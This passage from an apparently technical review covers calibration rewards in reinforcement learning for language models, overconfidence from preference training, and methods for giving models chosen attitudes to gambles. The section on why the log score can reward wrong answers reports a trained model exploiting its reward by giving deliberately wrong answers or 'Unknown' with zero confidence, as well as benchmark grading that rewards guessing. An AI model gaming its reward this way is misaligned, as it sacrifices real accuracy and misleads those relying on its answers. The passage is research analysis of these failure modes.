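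The pairs should come in two versions, one with a single label per pair and one with many. If unbounded margins cause the overconfidence, the logistic loss should do worse than the squared loss on single labels, and the gap should widen with more passes over the data. The gap should shrink when many labels reveal the true preference probabilities. If ECE depends only on distance from the reference, the curves for all four losses should coincide. Another set of pairs, in which confident wording wins no more often than its accuracy justifies, would show how much the raters contribute. Researchers would have to measure token probabilities, stated percentages and agreement across samples separately, because the loss could plausibly affect token probabilities and agreement while the raters' tastes determine the stated percentages.

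## Can rewarding calibrated confidence undo the overconfidence?

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected reward of p, while abstaining gets 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular benchmarks use the same grading, so developers who choose models by benchmark accuracy also favour guessing.

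OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking.

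Right-or-wrong rewards also do not depend on stated confidence. A correct answer earns 1 whether the model claims to be 60% or 99% sure, and a wrong one earns 0 either way. Like plain accuracy as a scoring rule, this reward is proper but not strictly proper, so it does not correct a model that starts training overconfident.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

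p > L/(1 + L).

The right side is the threshold, t. A penalty of 1 sets it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Giving a reward of t for abstaining and zero for an error creates the same threshold, because the expected reward is then p for answering and t for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty or threshold in the prompt, so that a model can guess when the penalty for errors is small and abstain when it is large. They tested this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to the summary of their results in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that always abstains.

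Moon tested twelve training checkpoints of four smaller open models and found that they barely responded to the threshold t. At t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should increase abstention. The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In a separate test, Moon told them how likely a candidate answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

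A developer can instead apply the threshold outside the model, by having the model state its confidence in each answer and discarding answers whose stated confidence is below t. This works only if the stated confidence is accurate, and rewards based only on whether the answer is right do nothing to ensure that.

### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to the right-or-wrong reward. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence q, and its reward is

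c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A correct answer thus earns 2q − q² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence to report is the true probability of being right, q = p, which earns p² on average. This reward rises with p, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. If one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 30%, the optimal policy always gives the first and reports 60% confidence. Its stated confidence is calibrated even though its outputs are fully concentrated on one answer.

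RLCR's reward can also be derived from penalties for errors. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the reward over many thresholds, treating the model as having abstained whenever its stated confidence is below the threshold. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which in effect covers every tolerance for error a user might have. Suppose also that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining at threshold t earns t. On average, a correct answer with confidence q then earns q + (1 − q²)/2, and a wrong one earns (1 − q²)/2. Doubling both amounts and subtracting 1 gives 2q − q² and −q², which are RLCR's rewards for correct and wrong answers.

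### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

The reward must include a term for correctness. With the Brier score alone, a model that accurately states its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 0 or 1. A model could therefore get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The log score alone has the same flaw.

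Adding 1 for a correct answer removes the flaw for the Brier score but not for the log score. With a log term, an honest model earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative until p reaches 1/(1 + e), about 0.27, so below that point an answer that is more likely to be correct gets a lower average reward. The average reward then rises, but it stays below zero until p is about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets exactly 0, which is higher than the average reward for an honest attempt at any question the model has less than about a 65% chance of getting right. Counting the Brier term twice creates a similar problem when that chance is below 50%.

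| Chance of being right | Honest reward, Brier term | Honest reward, Brier term counted twice | Honest reward, log term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every strictly proper scoring rule leads a forecaster who cannot influence the event to the same honest report. A language model can influence the event because it chooses the answer that its confidence refers to, so two proper rules can lead to opposite behaviour.

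Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give a general test in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A proper reward never favours a worse answer if a correct answer still earns at least as much as a wrong one as stated confidence, q, approaches zero. RLCR passes because both answers earn 0 in this limit. The log reward fails because the reward for a correct answer, 1 + ln q, falls without limit.

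The researchers then trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small chat model, with different rewards. The table shows its accuracy on two sets of questions. The first is a version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about supplied texts, in which the researchers had removed two of the sources at random. The second is the medium-difficulty problems from DeepMath, a mathematics dataset.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
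|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness and Brier counted twice | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and log × 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 40.6% |

Rewarding only the Brier or log score reduced accuracy to nearly zero on every dataset. When the log score was added to a reward for correctness, the model lost about two thirds of its accuracy on easy questions and nine tenths on hard ones, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0. Accuracy recovered when the log term was multiplied by 0.19, which limits the problem to questions the model has less than about a 1.3% chance of answering correctly.

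The theory identifies which rewards a model can exploit, but not whether training will lead it to exploit them. On the original HotpotQA, with all its sources in place, the model scored 64.7% with the full log term and 65.7% with correctness only. Some developers might welcome an "Unknown" on difficult questions, since a penalty of about 1.8 for each error also makes abstaining worthwhile when the chance of being right is below 65%. But the log reward gives the same reward for a false answer with zero confidence as for "Unknown", and the developer did not choose its threshold.

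### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with two relevant paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of them and another third lacked both. They compared RLCR against training with a right-or-wrong reward, and against using a second model that learned to predict when the first model's answers were correct. The last three columns of the table show averages over six other datasets, covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

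| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

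Under the right-or-wrong reward, the ECE equals the error rate on both sets of questions, and the AUROC is no better than guessing. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would get the same figures. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by one point. On the other datasets, it halved the base model's ECE to 0.21, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is still a large error. When they sampled several answers to one HotpotQA question, the confidence in the different answers added up to about 100%, as it should, but on unfamiliar datasets the total was often higher.

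Training on mathematics gave similar results. RLCR and the right-or-wrong reward reached almost the same accuracy (72.7% and 72.9%), but RLCR's ECE was 0.10, against 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward. On five datasets from other fields, the ECE was 0.25 for RLCR and 0.49 for the right-or-wrong reward. Adding a short round of supervised training on written analyses of uncertainty before RLCR lowered the ECE on those five datasets to 0.18 but cut accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%.

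RLCR's prompt asks the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, and this analysis could itself improve calibration. Removing it at test time raised the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding it to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards lowered the ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

This experiment began with a base model, so it shows that a calibration reward can prevent overconfidence but doesn't show that it can undo the effects of preference tuning. Tan and colleagues provide some evidence on whether it can undo them, since at least two of their three models, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct and Gemma 4 E2B Instruct, had already been tuned as chat models.

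### Penalizing overconfidence more heavily

The Brier term penalizes overstatement and understatement equally. Tan and colleagues also tested a Brier-log hybrid, which gives a reward of q, the stated confidence, for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This rises with p from zero, so giving a deliberately wrong answer never increases the expected reward. The function's curvature is 1/(1 − p), which is half that of the Brier score near p = 0 and almost the same as that of the log score near p = 1.

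If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, claiming 90% lowers the hybrid's average reward by 0.130, while claiming 50% lowers it by 0.047. Under the Brier term alone, either misstatement lowers the average reward by 0.040. The hybrid can also be produced by averaging rewards equally over all thresholds t, with abstaining earning 0 and errors carrying a penalty of t/(1 − t). This penalty becomes very large for demanding users, whose thresholds are close to 1.

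A perfectly trained model would report honestly under both rewards. A real model cannot always match its confidence to its accuracy, so the unequal penalties can matter, as they did for the forecaster who had to choose between two inaccurate reports. Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards, in this order: correctness only, several that penalize understatement more, RLCR, and rewards that penalize overstatement more. Models generally became less overconfident from the first reward to the last. The exception was Qwen 3 4B on DeepMath, which often failed to give its answers in the required format. GRPO's division by the standard deviation had caused overconfidence in earlier experiments, but it cannot explain this trend because the researchers left it out.

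A heavier penalty on overconfidence can reduce accuracy. On HotpotQA with missing sources, the hybrid reward's accuracy was within three points of the correctness-only reward's at every difficulty. But on medium DeepMath problems it was 22.6%, compared with 39.4% for correctness only and 38.0% for RLCR. The hybrid reward gives the policy no incentive to answer wrongly, so the lower accuracy presumably comes from how training proceeded rather than from the policy the reward favours.

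### Obstacles on the way to the optimum

Three difficulties can arise during training even if the best policy is accurate and calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can compare only the confidence values the model produces. If a model says "95%" or "100%" in every sampled answer, no sample shows that "60%" would have earned more.

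A training step that improves accuracy can also increase overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that the updates for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident on a question and tends to give its better answers higher confidence. Reinforcing those answers then raises the model's average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. The proof is about the direction of a single step, so it doesn't contradict RLCR's guarantee about the final policy.

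RLCR also gives the same reward to a correct answer and a wrong answer when both have zero confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which trains models that use tools such as web search, suggests that this tie could make learning unstable. The paper's alternative gives at least 1 for any correct answer and at most 0 for any wrong one, while still rewarding accurate confidence. It also proposes a simpler option that multiplies the Brier term by one third, so a correct answer receives at least two thirds of a point.

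### When the policy's own probability is the confidence

RLCR trains a confidence score that the model writes after its answer. When a model chooses from a list of options, the probability it gives to its choice can serve as the confidence score instead. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) shows that subtracting this probability from the right-or-wrong reward trains the model on the Brier score.

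Let p_a be the model's probability for option a, and let c_a be 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. The model samples an option and receives the reward c_a − p_a. The basic policy-gradient method multiplies this reward by the gradient of log p_a, treating the reward as a fixed number. Since p_a∇log p_a = ∇p_a, the average update is

Σ p_a(c_a − p_a)∇log p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a)∇p_a = −½∇Σ (p_a − c_a)².

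The last expression is half the negative gradient of the squared error. If the reward is c_a alone, the same steps give the gradient of the linear score, which is the probability assigned to the correct option. The best policy then puts all its probability on the likelier option, as a forecaster graded by that score would.

Suppose the first of two options is correct 70% of the time on questions that the model cannot tell apart. With the ordinary reward, choosing the first option always earns more on average, 0.7 against 0.3, so training keeps raising its probability p. If the chosen option's probability is subtracted from the reward, the first option earns 0.7 − p on average and the second earns 0.3 − (1 − p) = p − 0.7. Both are zero at p = 0.7, where training settles. The model is then calibrated, but it gives the less likely answer 30% of the time, whereas RLCR's optimal policy always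 gives the likelier answer and outputs a confidence of 70%.

If the correct option is known during training, minimizing the squared error directly reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Antunes and colleagues train their model this way, with proper scoring rules. Reinforcement learning is useful when the developer sees only the result of the chosen option. If a document is sent to the wrong office, for example, the developer learns that the choice was wrong but not which office was right.

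### Repairs after training

Developers can also keep the original reward or preference loss and correct the model after training. Temperature scaling takes the least effort. It divides the token scores by a constant, which developers can choose using only a set of questions with known answers, and it leaves accuracy unchanged. In their work on preference collapse, Xiao and colleagues instead propose calibration-aware fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights using a loss that includes calibration.

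*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called CALM. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own scale and offset, and trains the model's weights to predict correct answers with these adjustments in place. At the same time, it chooses the adjustments that make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible. Choosing them doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it relies on the model being overconfident to begin with. The method keeps rewarding spread even after the model is calibrated, so only the training on correct answers and the developer's choice of settings keep the model from becoming underconfident.

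They compared the repairs on four preference-tuned models. In the harder test, they trained on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, and then measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. The table gives the ECE, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | No repair | Temperature scaling | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.178 (66.8%) | 0.251 (66.8%) | 0.171 (64.1%) | 0.105 (64.5%) |
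| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 (44.7%) | 0.095 (44.7%) | 0.175 (42.2%) | 0.038 (45.0%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 (59.7%) | 0.061 (59.7%) | 0.181 (62.5%) | 0.088 (59.0%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 (59.8%) | 0.274 (59.8%) | 0.204 (49.3%) | 0.082 (51.6%) |

CALM was the only repair that lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of all four models, but it also lowered Mistral's accuracy by eight points. The researchers had chosen each method's settings for low ECE, requiring only that accuracy stay above 80% of its original level. Results for Tülu and Mistral varied considerably between runs. Calibration-aware fine-tuning made two models worse. Xiao and Hou helped develop both methods, so unfamiliarity with calibration-aware fine-tuning probably doesn't explain this.

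When the training and test questions came from the same multiple-choice collection, temperature scaling did best on three of the four models and brought the ECE below 0.06 on all of them. CALM's ECE ranged from 0.038 to 0.253. Calibration-aware fine-tuning raised accuracy but left the ECE near 0.24. For a narrow task with labelled examples, the method that needs the least compute may therefore be the best one.

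Antunes and colleagues found the same limit in their decision model. A temperature fitted on synthetic questions lowered the ECE on similar multiple-choice questions from 0.188 to 0.033, but it raised the average log loss from 0.123 to 0.232 on a public dataset of user requests with four options each. Moon's external threshold had a similar weakness. It clearly beat the models' own decisions to abstain at t = 0.5 when calibrated on the test questions themselves, but it did worse than those decisions at t = 0.75 when calibrated on one trivia dataset and tested on another.

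Free-form answers are less miscalibrated before any repair, at least when confidence is measured by agreement across samples. Jin and colleagues trained on one trivia dataset and tested on another. The average ECE of the four models was 0.085 with no repair, 0.067 with CALM and 0.111 with the best version of calibration-aware fine-tuning.

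## Can training give a model a chosen attitude to gambles?

A calibrated model may correctly estimate that an investment has a 60% chance of paying off, but whether it recommends the investment also depends on its attitude to gambles. Training with a KL penalty is neutral about chance variation in an answer's reward, so a developer who wants a cautious or daring model has to train for that attitude deliberately. Some researchers write an attitude to risk into the training objective, while others keep a standard loss and train on examples of cautious or daring behaviour.

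### A value function from prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to describe how people choose between gambles. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point. In their 1992 estimates for the median person, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x has the value −2.25x^0.88. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion. The curve is concave for gains, which makes people avoid risk, and convex for losses, which makes them gamble to escape a loss.

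Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, adapt this curve to answers labelled individually as good or bad. Let r be the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and z₀ the reference point. The value of an answer is

λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is good, and λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad.

Training maximizes the average value. The reference point is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, and training treats it as a constant. The exponent in the original curve made training numerically unstable, so the researchers replaced the curve with a sigmoid, which is also concave above the reference point and convex below it. A larger β makes the sigmoid flatten sooner, which they describe as more risk aversion for gains and more risk seeking for losses.

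However, the gains and losses here are changes in an answer's log-probability, not payoffs the model might choose between. The curve also describes an imagined reader's attitude, not the model's. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles.

The curvature determines which examples influence training. When β(r − z₀) is 5 or −5, an example's weight in the gradient is only 2.7% of what it would be at the reference point. Examples that the policy gets badly wrong therefore have little effect in KTO, as with the Savage loss. This protects against mislabelled examples but can also prevent the policy from learning difficult ones.

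The S-shaped curve does not make the policy hedge when raters disagree. If a share g of raters call an answer good and the two weights are equal to 1, the answer's average value is

(1 − g) + (2g − 1) · σ(β(r − z₀)).

This is the expected score under the linear scoring rule, with the sigmoid in place of the reported probability. Training therefore makes the answer more likely whenever g exceeds one half, however narrow the majority. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters disagree about two answers, the optimal KTO policy with equal weights always gives the answer the majority prefers.

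The weights λ_D and λ_U are meant to express loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, so standard KTO has none. With unequal weights, training pushes an answer up only if

g > λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U).

Setting λ_U to 2.25 times λ_D raises this threshold from 50% to 69%. A penalty of 2.25 for wrong answers would set the same threshold for answering instead of abstaining. This produces a kind of caution about disputed answers, but a developer could get the same average loss by instead including each bad example 2.25 times as often. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the good examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. They suggest that more weight on bad examples may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

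They tested several versions by training a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over UltraFeedback. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| Standard KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO, value function concave everywhere | 42.5% | 43.2% |
| KTO, linear value function | 42.0% | 6.1% |
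| KTO, good examples at half weight | 47.0% | 30.5% |
| KTO, good examples at double weight | 43.0% | 45.3% |

The shape of the value function clearly affected accuracy. The linear version probably did so badly on BBH because its training signal never weakens, however far the policy has moved. But the main experiments measure accuracy and answer quality, not how the trained model chooses between gambles, so they do not show that KTO makes a model loss-averse.

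### Drift from the reference model as the risk

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ra-DPO, which applies a risk measure to the policy's drift from the reference policy. A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number and can give bad outcomes more weight than an average would. One example is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst x% of outcomes, for a chosen x. The measure in Ra-DPO is "nested" because Ra-DPO applies it at every token instead of once to the whole answer.

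Suppose the reference policy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the trained policy gives them 60%, 39% and 1%. The average of log(π_ref/π), weighted by the reference policy's probabilities, is 0.15, which suggests little drift. The average over the worst tenth of cases is 2.30, because that tenth consists entirely of the third token, whose probability fell from 10% to 1%. A cautious measure like this one therefore shows a large change in a rare token that the overall average would mostly hide.

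Ra-DPO sums these values along each answer and changes DPO's loss from −log σ(βρ) to −log σ(βρ − δ), where δ is β times the amount by which the rejected answer's total exceeds the chosen answer's. A second version multiplies δ by an adjustable weight and lets only the rejected answer's total affect the gradient, so training discourages drift along that answer. Replacing the risk measure with a plain average gives TDPO, an earlier token-level form of DPO.

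Zhang and colleagues trained small models on film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They report that models trained with Ra-DPO generally drifted less than those trained with TDPO and ordered preference pairs at least about as accurately. They also used AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers to general instructions. After a correction for length, the second version of Ra-DPO won 55.7% of comparisons, TDPO 52.2% to 53.0%, KTO 50.2% and DPO 44.7%. The paper names both GPT-4 and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model as the opponent, but win rates this high are plausible only against Pythia.

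All methods used the same hyperparameters, and Ra-DPO adds a restraint that DPO lacks. Part of its advantage over DPO might therefore come from stronger regularization, which a larger β could also provide. Even if the risk measure itself reduces drift, a policy that drifts less from a risk-seeking starting model would keep more of that model's risk-seeking behavior.

### Risk about opponents and raters

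Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, apply risk measures to the chance of winning a comparison. They build on a method that treats preference training as a game between two policies. Both policies answer the same prompt, and each one's payoff is the chance that a rater prefers its answer. Earlier versions of the game maximize the average payoff. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average over the opponent's answers with a risk measure R, and the game then settles on a policy in which

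π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(R[P(y, y′)]/β).

P(y, y′) is the chance that a rater prefers y to the opponent's answer y′. Both players end up with the same policy, so training requires only one model.

In the earlier example, answer X beats every opponent 75% of the time, while answer Y has the same average but wins only 51% of the time against half of them. If the pool of opponents is fixed, CVaR over the worst quarter of them gives X a score of 0.75 and Y 0.51. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, the new policy gives X 1.3 times as often as Y at β = 1 and 11 times as often at β = 0.1. The logit objective would favor Y. CVaR therefore makes the objective risk-averse, but the risk concerns which opponent an answer meets.

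The framework can also apply risk measures to prompts, pairs of answers, or groups such as raters or types of harm. A risk measure over opponents or groups changes the policy the game settles on. A risk measure over prompts or pairs acts on the loss, and Horwitz and colleagues find that it affects only the course of training, leaving the best policy for each prompt unchanged. The main method keeps IPO's squared loss but changes the margin that minimizes it.

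The policies were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels answers for helpfulness and harm. A policy won a comparison only if a judge preferred its answer and a separate model rated that answer safer. The table shows the average win rate on the worst eighth of 100 prompts in each category. The "entropic" measure gives exponentially more weight to worse outcomes, and τ sets how strongly.

| Objective | Random prompts | Helpfulness and safety conflict | Severe harm | Mild harm |
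|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, worst eighth | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

Only the entropic measure with τ = 10 did better than the average payoff in all four categories, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent across them. The other three measures did better on random and conflicting prompts and slightly worse on both kinds of harm. The worst eighth of 100 prompts is only 12 or 13 prompts, and the reported uncertainties range from about 5 to 12 percentage points. The test also measures performance on the hardest prompts, whereas the training objective concerns performance against the hardest opponents.

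The risk-trained policies' results also varied less across answers, with roughly a third to a fifth of the starting model's variance and less variance than policies trained on the average payoff. Horwitz and colleagues describe the outputs as more deterministic, so risk aversion about opponents may also have made them less varied. They did not test whether the policies would choose a sure payment over a gamble.

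### How training for good conduct changed investments

A model's attitude to gambles can also change when nobody intends it to. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained a Mistral model on questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers. They trained separate versions on examples of harmless, helpful or honest behaviour, and another version on all three sets. Each set had about 60 examples, of which they held back a quarter for testing.

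The researchers then offered each model $10 and let it invest any part of the money in an asset that was equally likely to double in value or become worthless. Across 100 attempts, the original model invested an average of $6.98, the harmless version $5.00 and the helpful version $4.98. The version trained on all three sets invested only $1.82.

The asset returns exactly the stake on average, so a strictly risk-averse investor would invest nothing and a risk-neutral one would be indifferent between all amounts. The amounts invested can therefore show which models were more willing to gamble, but a $5 investment is not evidence of risk aversion in the economist's sense.

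The shift also appeared in a more realistic choice between a fund of large American companies and government bonds. With average returns from past recessions, the original model put 43% of its money into the fund, and the version trained on all three sets put in 4%. With returns from other periods, the figures were 54% and 35%. Telling the models to love risk did not remove the difference.

Part of this may be a general tendency to avoid committing to an answer. When the researchers asked the models to predict companies' investment from earnings calls, the average score fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the version trained on all three sets. Both "no change" and "no information" count as zero, so a model that avoided predictions would score nearly the same as one that predicted no change.

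All the trained versions used the training platform's default loss, so the shape of the loss cannot explain why one invested $5.00 and another $1.82. The difference must come from the content or number of the examples, since the most cautious version had three times as many. The researchers found that only the harmlessness questions had anything to do with risk, so examples that never mention money can change how a model invests.

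### Training on choices between lotteries

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, trained models to adopt chosen attitudes to gambles. They generated pairs of lotteries and used a utility function to label the preferred one in each pair. The functions ranged from strongly risk-averse to strongly risk-seeking, and one followed prospect theory.

The difference between these targets can be large. A gamble with equal chances of $50 and $140 is worth $95 on average. A person with logarithmic utility values it at about $84 and would take a sure $100 instead. In the standard form of the risk-seeking function that Wang and colleagues used most prominently, utility is proportional to the sixth power of the money. A person with that utility values the gamble at about $125 and would choose it over the sure $100.

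The labels contained some randomness. If U₁ and U₂ are the expected utilities of two lotteries, the simulated person picks the first with probability

σ(s(U₁ − U₂)),

where s sets how sensitive the choice is to the difference. This is a Bradley-Terry model with expected utility as the reward, so it fits DPO's assumptions exactly.

The researchers trained six models on each target, once with supervised training on the preferred option and once with DPO. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct made the labelled choice on new lotteries. The last column shows the accuracy of the target utility function itself, which is below 100% because of the random labels.

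| Target | Supervised | DPO | Target function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic utility | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Strongly risk-seeking | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Strongly risk-averse (exponential) | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

DPO was more accurate in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. Training was also much more effective than putting examples in the prompt, since showing a model up to 40 labelled choices did not improve its accuracy. Telling a model to be aggressive or cautious changed its score on a standard questionnaire about financial risk, but such instructions cannot specify a utility function precisely.

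To see how far the new attitudes spread, Wang and colleagues first gave the DPO models choices among four lotteries instead of two. Accuracy was between 71% and 94%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then used DOSPERT, a questionnaire about how likely someone is to take risks in five areas of life. The model trained to seek risk scored highest on financial risk-taking and also rated risky situations as less dangerous. The models differed much less on health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life, probably because the training lotteries were all about money.

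### Stated attitudes and choices can disagree

The risk attitude a model describes may differ from the one its choices show. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, asked models to answer on behalf of 400 invented people. Llama 3 8B Instruct classified 44% of the men and 4% of the women as risk-loving. But when it chose between gambles and sure payments for the same people, the fitted loss-aversion factor was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women, so the stereotype in its descriptions had almost no effect on its choices. A factor below 1 means that losses counted for less than equal gains, the reverse of loss aversion.

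Liu, Yang and Tam then used DPO to train models to prefer statements that matched each person's supposed attitude. For a risk-seeking person, the chosen statement might describe bets as thrilling and the rejected one might favour safe options. They report that this brought the models' decisions closer to each person's expected attitude, especially in complex tasks. Training with the same loss produced opposite attitudes for different people because the chosen and rejected statements differed.

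*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) is the largest comparison of stated attitudes and choices. The study tested 54 models from six companies and kept the 29 that answered competently and consistently enough for their scores to be meaningful. Each model completed two surveys, including DOSPERT, and two sets of lottery choices. Each also advised people on real dilemmas, such as whether to leave a job for a new career, and rated advice from other models.

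The models' survey scores did not correlate with their lottery scores. Models with more risk-tolerant survey answers also gave riskier advice and preferred riskier advice from others, but their lottery choices predicted neither. In experiments with 547 people, survey answers also predicted which advice a person preferred, while lottery choices did not. Five newer models tested later roughly followed the same trend between survey scores and advice.

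A model's survey answers and lottery choices can suggest different attitudes to risk. Claude Opus 5 rated its likelihood of going whitewater rafting at high water as 5 out of 7. Given a choice between a 1% chance of $10 million and a certain $30,000, it recommended the certain payment, although the gamble is worth $100,000 on average. Fish and colleagues suggest that its survey score reflects openness to new experiences, while its lottery choices reflect caution about money. But limiting the survey to its financial questions gave similar results, so the subject matter cannot be the whole explanation.

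Small stakes can also hide a model's attitude to risk. When the prize was $10, many models calculated the average payoffs and picked the option with the higher one. Differences between models became clear only with prizes of at least $1,000, so a model that looks risk-neutral in a $10 lottery may be cautious when the stakes are higher.

These findings leave it unclear how much lottery training would help a developer who wants more cautious advice. Wang and colleagues reliably changed their models' lottery choices, but across existing models such choices are a poor predictor of the advice a model gives. Fish and colleagues did not vary anyone's training, so their correlations do not show whether lottery training would change advice. A direct test would be to give the career dilemmas to the models that Wang and colleagues trained.

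### The content of the examples and the form of the loss

In the studies that changed how models handle money, the models' attitude to risk came from the training examples. Ouyang and colleagues kept the same loss and varied the examples, and Liu, Yang and Tam taught different attitudes using only DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Horwitz and colleagues changed the objective, but none of their main experiments measured choices between gambles.

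Only Wang and colleagues trained models on the same lottery labels with two different losses and then measured the models' lottery choices. They reported accuracy, which does not show whether the mistakes were too cautious or too daring. The supervised and DPO losses, when fully minimised, should nearly always favour the same lottery, so DPO's higher accuracy presumably comes from how training proceeded. So none of the seven studies tests whether the form of a preference loss gives a model an attitude to gambles.

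Theory gives some idea of what such a test would find. Suppose that raters choose between lotteries according to the formula σ(s(U₁ − U₂)), that the reference policy picks either option half the time, and that the trained policy can fit every pair. DPO's best margin then gives the policy a probability of

σ((s/β)(U₁ − U₂))

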